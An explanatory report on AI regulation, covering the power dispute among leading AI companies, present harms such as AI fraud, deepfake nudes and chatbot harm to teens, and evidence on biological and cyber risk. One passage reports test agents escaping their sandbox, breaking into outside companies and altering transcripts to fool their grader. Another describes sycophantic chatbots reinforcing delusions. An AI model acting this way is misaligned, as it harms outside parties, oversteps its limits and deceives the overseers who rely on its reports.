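# Regulating AI Misuse: Public Protection, the Power of Leading AI Companies, and the Choice Between Present Harms and Catastrophic Risk

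## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to stop people from using it for fraud, hacking or more serious harm, and to stop the systems themselves from causing damage. The same rules can shift power within the industry. Large companies can afford tests and audits more easily than small ones, and a government that can block a model gains power over its developer. So people who agree that AI can do harm still disagree about whether a given rule protects the public or the leading companies.

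An argument in August 2026 that showed the disagreement clearly began with a rumor about Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, called this "completely false," according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*, and Baker thanked him for correcting the record. The remark remains hearsay, but the policy argument that followed does not depend on it.

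According to a summary on the Japanese site TechFeed, Baker argued that society has only two ways to respond to dangerous AI. It can leave the technology with a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. Baker preferred to spread it because trusting absolute power to be benevolent has seldom worked. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI czar, agreed, writing that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize." Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks also objected that a new agency would work like the state offices that license American drivers, holding up models for approval while China accepted no such delay.

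On August 15 Amodei responded by calling the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely "a false choice." He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also said that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because the best models need enormous computing resources, and that giving models away moves some of that power to whoever owns the chips. He thought well-made rules could reduce the dangers, constrain the leading companies and leave room for smaller ones, partly through exemptions based on size. Kahn agreed that the choice is a false one, noting that San Francisco regulates food safety and still has more than 3,000 restaurants, but he acknowledged that big chains probably comply more easily.

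Baker had also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI. Amodei attributed this dislike to a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). If Amodei is right, giving control to either companies or officials will reassure few people.

### Kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A swindler who clones a woman's voice and phones her parents for money is misusing a voice generator, even though the generator works as designed. An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by a system that fails at its job, such as a medical chatbot that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse.

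An incident close to loss of control occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, adds that the agents coordinated through a software repository shared by their separate environments, and later altered their activity transcripts to trick the automated grader. The episode meets half of the definition because the agents acted against their developers' intentions, but OpenAI could still intervene and paused parts of its training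 for two weeks.

The line between misuse and accident is blurry in such cases. *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses further incidents that arose in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. A poorly contained test can cause the same damage as an agent that gets around good containment, and only an investigation can establish which occurred.

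The cause matters because it determines which remedy could work. A filter that blocks requests for help with a burglary, for example, does little to stop a model from breaking out of its test environment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) links misuse to the safeguards that developers build and how they test them. He links loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

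Two other terms distinguish harms by timing and size. Present harms, sometimes called near-term harms, such as harm to teenagers from conversations with chatbots, are already occurring and can be counted. Kahn reports that OpenAI released a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026, with added safeguards around self-harm and eating disorders, while it faced legal scrutiny over the chatbot's interactions with young people. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very large numbers of people or permanently removes human control, such as an epidemic caused by a pathogen designed with a model's help.

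The two sets of terms draw different distinctions. That epidemic would be both misuse and a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face is a present harm, with identifiable victims and a date, but it is also the incident that people who worry about catastrophe cite most often. In much of the public argument, people blur these distinctions by using "misuse" for small, current harms and "loss of control" for large, future ones.

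### Words for companies and rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The group changes as companies catch up or fall behind. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes, Sacks says that Anthropic and OpenAI currently have a "duopoly" by market share, revenue growth and capability. An incumbent is a company that already holds a leading position in a market, so both are incumbents too.

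Anthropic and OpenAI mostly let customers use their best models only through the companies' own services. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights (also called parameters), the numbers that the model acquired in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The Beijing company Moonshot AI did this on July 27, 2026 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as described in News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). In its position on open weights, Anthropic warns that developers can hardly apply guardrails to such models or monitor their use, and can never recall them. Supporters of open release value this lack of developer control because it means that no company or official can cut users off.

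Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. Even without capture, a rule can give large companies a cost advantage over small ones, because both must pay for the same audit. Critics of Anthropic allege both capture and a cost advantage, often in the same sentence, but each claim needs its own evidence.

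Finally, concentration of power means economic, political or technical control in the hands of a few companies or officials. The definition includes officials because a rule that reduces the power of every AI company but lets one government department decide who may use the best models still leaves power concentrated.

### Three positions

People who oppose concentrating power over AI to protect the public can still believe that AI is dangerous. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. He objects that, in the name of safety, a handful of private companies increasingly decide who works at the frontier, what research they may pursue and how much the rest of society gets to see. Officials can misuse such control as easily as executives. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* notes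 that within two weeks both the US government and Anthropic restricted what others could do with frontier models, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* objects that the White House was making such decisions without clear rules. On this view, if many people control a dangerous technology, defenders have tools and citizens have alternatives, whereas a monopoly on it may be impossible to undo. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, says he would change his mind if there were good reason to believe that one model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

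Those who would put present harms first argue that legislatures can gather evidence about them. Victims can testify, agencies can count complaints, and lawmakers can amend a law if complaints do not fall after it passes. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe this way, and some of the best-known forecasts come from companies that sell the technology. Legislatures also have limited attention, so time spent on hypothetical disasters delays action on known harms. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) take a similar position in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, though their essay is mainly a warning about weak law. They recall that technology companies facing calls in 2019 to ban police use of facial recognition began to say they favored regulation. Washington State then passed a law, supported by Microsoft, that offered optional audits instead of the ban many advocates wanted.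 The three writers fear the same outcome nationally, through a federal law that requires basic disclosure and bars states from requiring more.

The case for binding the leading developers is that courts cannot compensate a population for an epidemic the way they can compensate a fraud victim, so protection has to come before the event. Voluntary restraint is weak protection because each company expects to lose ground if it slows down alone. And since only a few companies train the most capable models, a law can address the danger at its source without affecting most of the industry. Both lawmakers and executives make this case. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls the summer's incidents a "warning shot" and says that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably prevent models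 from going rogue. Anthropic, itself a leading developer, holds that publishing safety practices is no longer enough. Its framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks for federal duties on frontier developers while leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states.

Opposing concentrated power and giving priority to present harms are separate positions, so a person can hold both, either or neither. The first concerns who gains power, and the second concerns which harm to address first. Someone who wants tough laws on scams and child safety, enforced in ordinary courts, and no federal licensing office holds both. An official who is content with three giant AI companies as long as they stop the scams holds only the second. Naam holds only the first, worrying most about concentration without ranking today's frauds ahead of future disasters. Someone who would leave frontier AI development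 to a few supervised companies to make a catastrophe less likely holds neither.

Binding rules can be combined with the other positions too. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a compulsory waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. He would also require the company to have first offered the model to the public for at least 90 days. His proposal would slow the leading companies and deny them private use of their best work. The political camps have also mixed. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that people on the left who distrusted AI companies long distrusted AI safety researchers too, as members of the same Silicon Valley tribe, until these critics and the researchers came together in the late summer of 2026.

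### May 2023 to December 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate panel to consider licensing the most capable models, and later that year Amodei urged senators to set up a testing and auditing regime. By June 2025 Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which it did not pass. California enacted SB 53, a safety law for large frontier developers, that September, and in October Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*), and the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and two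 open letters appeared. One, whose signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, opposed restrictions on open-weight models. Amodei signed the other, which asked the US government to support tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The exchange with Baker and Sacks followed in August. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, saying the industry was "gambling with our lives," and four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the leading companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*), while Sacks told the companies to go ahead without waiting for Washington. Federal legislation had largely stalled (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles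 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) by the time Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They take control in January 2027. On November 30 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Representative Greg Casar replied the same day that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*), and on December 2 Patel published his amendment.

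## Present misuse of AI and the rules that reach it

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of bills in Congress, contained one enacted law on August 3, 2026: the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent. Anyone who wants government to start with present harms can therefore judge that approach by one new federal law and by what officials can do with older laws on fraud, stalking and deceptive business.

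A rule can apply to the offender, the platform that carries the result (such as a social network), the deployer that builds a product on a model and offers it to customers, or the developer that trained the model. Rules for offenders and platforms mostly govern what people do with AI and how platforms respond to complaints. These rules matter to the dispute over corporate power because a start-up can usually obey them without paying for tests or audits before it sells anything.

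### Fraud by impersonation

Investment scams take the most money among the complaints compiled in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which the public files with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In the cryptocurrency version, the scammer typically makes contact by text message, advertisement or dating app, moves the conversation to a messaging service, and steers the victim to a fake trading site that shows invented profits. A chatbot lets the scammer quickly produce thousands of conversations, each worded differently, and AI-generated video can add a fake endorsement from a celebrity or chief executive.

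AI can also imitate someone the victim trusts. In business email compromise, an employee receives a message in the boss's style, or a call in the boss's cloned voice, asking for a wire transfer. In "distress" scams, a cloned voice sounds like a relative in trouble.

People filed about a million complaints with the center in 2025 and reported $20.9 billion in losses. About 2% of the complaints mentioned AI, and these accounted for 4% of the losses.

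| Crime type, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.0 billion | $30 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million |
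| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7 million |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | $122 million | $3 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | $216 million | $10 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | $32 million | $0 |

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it refers to AI at all. The count therefore misses victims who never realized that a voice or video was synthetic, which the FBI believes is true of many investment victims. It would also include someone who lost money to an ordinary swindle that advertised an AI trading program. The FBI's tables for older victims show that it did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so these data cannot show whether the problem is growing.

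The loss figures also don't show how much of the loss AI caused. Organized criminal groups in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to run the scams, are behind much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud that took $7.2 billion from Americans in 2025. Those groups would still operate without chatbots, though they might need more workers or reach fewer victims. AI's contribution is clearer in fake distress calls, which depend far more on the cloned voice, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to them.

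AI-related complaints from people aged 60 and over involve average losses of about $112,000, compared with $38,500 for all complaints from that age group. The gap probably reflects the large share of investment fraud among AI-related losses more than AI making fraud more effective.

Fraud is a crime whatever tool the offender uses, and the pending federal bills mostly add penalties or duties. As Steptoe summarizes them, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would prohibit digital impersonation with intent to defraud and provide for cooperation with foreign police. The AI Scam Prevention Act would also prohibit impersonation with intent to defraud and, like the QUIET Act, would require disclosure of AI on certain calls. The NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness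 and create a process for removing unauthorized copies. The SCAM Act would make platforms verify the identity of advertisers. Congress had passed none of these bills by August 3.

As Steptoe describes them, none of the six would require a developer to test a model or get permission to release it. A small company that sells automated phone agents would have to add a disclosure to its calls, which is cheap. Verifying advertisers costs more, but that duty falls on platforms that sell advertising.

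Regulators have meanwhile used existing law against companies that scammers rely on. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled with two payment processors (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026). One agreed to pay $12 million over allegations that it processed payments for companies fronting for fraudulent businesses, and the other $4.85 million over accounts for merchants that it allegedly knew, or should have known, were engaged in overseas technical support scams. Later that month the FTC asked for public comment on whether to extend its impersonation rule to how platforms target advertisements (Newsroom America, 2026). The FBI also credits Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. These measures apply whether or not the scammer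 used AI.

### Sexual images made without consent

A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude in a few clicks. The user can take the photograph from a social media page or a school yearbook, then post the result, send it to the victim's family, or threaten to do either unless the victim sends money or real nudes.

The largest figures measure the supply of tools. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), an article by lawyers who represent victims, puts downloads of nudify apps at 483 million by April 2026 and their lifetime revenue at more than $122 million. Downloads don't show the number of victims, because one person may download several apps and may use them on many people or none. The article also cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children who had sexual deepfakes made of them in 2025. Any such number is an estimate, because people often cannot find out that a fake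 image of them exists.

Police data capture far less. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions in 2025 about sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish intimate pictures, but in most of these cases the offender first tricks the victim into sending real pictures. Only 1,764 complaints of extortion of any kind and 763 of harassment or stalking mentioned AI.

AI is more clearly the cause of harm from fake nudes than from fraud. Faking a nude photograph used to take skill and time, and many of today's offenders would not have bothered. Even so, one case can mix old and new harms. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, harassed women he had dated by sending threats, genuine nude pictures, and AI-generated sexual images of the women and their relatives. The threats and real pictures would have done damage without AI, but the generated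 images gave him new material for blackmail, which he used to demand real nudes.

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used over 100 web-based models, many more than the leading companies offer. Beck infers that Strahler probably sought out models made for adult content. If so, safety rules for frontier developers would have done little to stop him.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act in operation

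President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, and the part aimed at offenders took effect immediately. It covers real images and "digital forgeries," which include AI-generated ones. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) sets out what prosecutors must prove about a forgery of an adult:

- The defendant knowingly published an intimate image of an identifiable person without that person's consent.
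- A reasonable viewer could not tell the image from an authentic one.
- The image showed nothing of public concern and nothing that the person had voluntarily exposed in public or for commercial purposes.
- The publication caused harm, or the defendant intended it to.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. The realism requirement could matter at a trial. One of Strahler's victims noticed that the images she received looked glossy and mismatched, but Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether the images were realistic enough.

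The platforms' duties began a year later, on May 19, 2026. To have an image removed, a victim sends a signed request that identifies it, states in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and gives contact details, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* lists the services covered as websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and services that routinely publish nonconsensual images. The duty applies to nonprofits but not to broadband or email providers. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

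The Justice Department announced that Strahler became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. He was sentenced to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Given the Act's maximum sentence, most of that term must rest on the older offenses in his plea, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse.

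Beck describes two other prosecutions, both announced on May 20. A 51-year-old from New Jersey allegedly posted AI-generated videos of famous women on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. A 20-year-old from Texas allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women and girls, with some images made from yearbook pictures. Beck thinks the law has proved useful against such prolific offenders and persistent harassers, but doubts that it can prevent a classmate or former boyfriend from making a single image.

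Enforcement against platforms has been gentler. Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to large companies, including Amazon, Meta and X. On May 20 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which invites victims to complain if a platform hasn't removed the images within 48 hours. The FTC appears not to have sued any platform under the Act so far.

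Some evidence suggests that the threat of a penalty will work. Before the deadline, researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images to X and reported half as nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed the images reported under copyright law far more quickly, according to the University of Michigan's *Legal pressure key to removing nonconsensual nudity online*, so the company evidently could act fast when it had a legal reason to. In the week before the deadline, Indicator's reporters checked the reporting forms at 16 apps and platforms, according to *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. They found reporting mechanisms, but only a test with actual requests would show whether platforms remove images in time.

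Fast removal also puts lawful images at risk. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* objects that the Act gives users no right to appeal a removal and sets no penalty for bad-faith requests. A platform can be fined for leaving an image up but not for taking a lawful one down, so it has a reason to remove whatever anyone reports.

Small AI developers escape most of the burden because the duty to remove images applies to hosting, not to training a model. The duty does cover small platforms, since the definition of a covered platform has no size threshold. A volunteer forum with one moderator has the same 48 hours as Meta to remove an image. The forum's request form may cost little, but someone has to check the inbox every weekend.

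Rules aimed at the tools themselves raise the conflict over competition more directly. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. Masnick (2026) condemns both nudify apps and Grok's handling of such images but calls the law badly drafted, far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A broad ban can threaten companies that make general image editors as well as those that make nudify apps, and a small company is less able than xAI to fight it in court. Action through app stores can be narrower. On July 16, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps, an approach that leaves other image software alone.

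### Cybercrime by ordinary criminals

Most cybercrime, apart from the advanced attacks that worry national security officials, starts with deception. A chatbot writes a convincing email, an employee enters a password on a fake page, and the criminal uses the password to steal data or install ransomware, which locks the victim's files until someone pays. The FBI also describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, sometimes perhaps with deepfakes, apparently to gain access to the employer's network. Victims of employment scams involving AI reported losing almost $13 million in 2025.

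There is little evidence that AI has increased this kind of crime. Of the 10,153 complaints in 2025 about data breaches, ransomware, malware, hijacked phone numbers and networks of hijacked computers, only 144 mentioned AI, and these accounted for about $6 million of the $518 million in losses.

These figures are probably too low, and for ransomware they are nearly useless. A company whose files are locked usually cannot tell whether a chatbot helped write the malicious code. The FBI's ransomware losses also leave out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount. The total of zero dollars for AI-related ransomware therefore means only that 16 complainants mentioned AI and none of them reported a loss.

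Trends in the wider data do not show whether chatbots are driving the rise in phishing either. Complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, but changes in how people report may explain as much of that seventeenfold rise as chatbots do. The FBI also had no label for AI-related complaints before 2025, so there is no earlier count to compare. Better evidence would have to come from seized computers or from AI companies' records of what criminals typed.

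Breaking into a computer is already illegal, so a new offense would add little against attackers the police cannot find. The FBI's advice is mostly for potential victims: keep backups offline, eliminate default passwords and require a second form of identification at login. These defenses work whether a person or a chatbot wrote the phishing email, and they require no action by AI developers.

A developer that runs its model as an online service can also watch for customers who use it for crime and close their accounts. Requiring this by law would burden small developers somewhat, since monitoring takes staff, and would miss criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

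### Chatbots and vulnerable users

A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is a failed product rather than a case of misuse, because nobody intends the harm. Since there is no offender, rules can apply only to the companies that make and sell the chatbot.

The harm usually begins with a "sycophantic" model, one that tends to agree with its user. Someone with a delusion or a plan for self-harm talks to it at length, and the chatbot reinforces the idea when a friend might have objected or called for help. In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, citing reports of deaths, hospitalizations and psychological harm. They asked for safety testing, warning labels, independent audits and incident reports, with a deadline of January 16, 2026 (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech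 Policy Roundup*).

Those reports describe individual cases and don't provide a count like the one the FBI keeps for fraud. Measuring the harm would require knowing how many vulnerable people use chatbots and how many of them would have come to harm anyway. Even a chat log, which records the model's output in unusual detail, cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants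 to work with the states. These are still allegations, and each would require proof of what the company knew, what it told customers and what the chatbot did.

Lawsuits over misleading safety claims don't require a small developer to file forms or buy audits in advance, although one large judgment could ruin the company. But the remedies in the attorneys general's letter include independent audits and safety tests, which cost money before any harm occurs and burden small companies most.

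The federal bills vary in the same way. Steptoe lists the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act as bills that would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, which means building or buying a checking system. The SAFE BOTs Act would require only that a chatbot tell minors that it is an AI and not a licensed professional. The House passed that requirement on June 29, 2026 as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act. This cheaper rule has advanced further in Congress, but a teenager in crisis may well ignore a notice that the chatbot is a machine.

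### How tractable these harms are

The claim that present harms are easier to act on is strongest for sexual deepfakes. Reports of students using nudify tools on classmates emerged in October 2023. Victims and their families testified before Congress, including Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate made explicit images of her. Few proposals about catastrophic risk have had such witnesses. The Senate approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously, and Trump signed it about 19 months after the first reports. By then, almost every state had passed a law on deepfakes.

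Measuring the results has gone less well. Platforms do not have to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, so Techdirt urged them to add those numbers to their transparency reports. Without those numbers, the best check may be to repeat the audit of X now that the 48-hour rule applies. For fraud, the FBI's 2025 figures can serve as a baseline if the bureau keeps its definition unchanged.

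Operating from abroad protects many offenders, though not all. Italian authorities told the United States about two sites that published fake sexual images of famous women. On June 10, 2026, French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run them, and two days later American officials announced that they had seized both sites under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That took three governments, and most local police departments have no such help with a single complaint. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) said these cases are becoming harder to prosecute. When an offender is out of reach, a payment processor or an app store within the country may be the only party a regulator can act against.

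Copies are a harder problem because an image can spread through a whole school in an afternoon, long before a 48-hour deadline expires. The removal duty also extends only to what the FTC calls "known identical copies," so a cropped or recolored version may need a new request. The agency has asked platforms to consider hashing, which gives each removed image a digital fingerprint so that software can block reposts. It has also asked them to share those fingerprints with organizations that help victims, but the Act requires neither step.

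The industry is also less opposed to rules on conduct. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which speaks for start-ups it calls "Little Tech," wants the federal government to keep authority over AI development. Its December 2025 plan, as Lau and colleagues describe it, would still let states police harmful uses such as fraud, and would add parental controls and disclosures for minors. That same month Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, while Sacks said the administration would leave alone state laws that protect children online. The firm has an obvious interest in this division of authority because it leaves most decisions about building and releasing models to AI companies. Rules on fraud and sexual images don't cover those decisions, so they would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's tests.

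## The evidence on catastrophic risk and whether it displaces present harms

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no victims to count, whereas the FBI can count fraud complaints. People who want binding rules on frontier developers rely on indirect evidence from laboratory trials, hacking tests, and a few incidents in which AI agents got past their developers' controls. Many skeptics accept these findings but doubt that what they describe would lead to mass death. Some also argue that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from the people AI is harming now, which is a claim about politics that researchers can test separately.

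### What AI adds to a novice's chances in biology

The main fear about biological misuse is that a model could help an untrained person do work that used to require a specialist. Researchers call the resulting gain in ability "uplift." To measure it, they give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone over eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,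 with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

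The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for untrained people using mid-2025 models, but a modest effect remains quite possible. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Some readers took the result as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing the work. That view has some support, since both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another cause. In one task, the models often gave wrong advice about which materials and method to use, a choice participants could make entirely on a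 computer before starting the lab work. Only 29 of the 77 people with AI used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. Both articles come from SecureBio, which exists to reduce such dangers, but it carried out the transcript analysis with the research institute RAND, and the finding about wrong advice is specific enough for others to check.

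Uplift is much larger for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was small, with 47 people from science and engineering and ten from other fields. The models also often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so the result mostly reflects the models' own knowledge. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater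 for digital analysis than for physical work.

Anthropic has tested whether its model, Claude, helps novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. In 2024 it ran a small experiment with basic biological procedures and found no evidence that Claude helped. It later gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), people using Claude 4 models without the usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than people using only the internet. Anthropic then put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Several other developers also added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out such help through testing, according to the *International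 AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Under this precautionary standard, a developer adds safeguards when it cannot show that a model is safe, even if nobody has shown that a novice could build a weapon with it.

It is also difficult to choose what to compare a model with. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection tried to estimate this for its model Beam by comparing novices who planned with Beam to novices who planned with Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release one more model, but if every developer measures its model against the last one released, each step can look small while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. Reflection's trial was also too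 small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Some of the requests apparently came from state laboratories, according to Enikos' Greek article on a *New York Times* analysis. A trained scientist with a working laboratory already has most of what the novices in Active Site's trial lacked. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford quoted in the same article, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited" and worries more about models trained directly on genetic data. Those models are improving steadily, but the experts consulted for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) saw no fundamental shift in early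 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and cyberattacks

The evidence is stronger for hacking, because a model can do the whole job itself. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

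Anthropic benefits commercially when customers believe its models are powerful, but outsiders can check much of this account. Maintainers confirmed the value of some discoveries by issuing fixes, including one for the OpenBSD flaw. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

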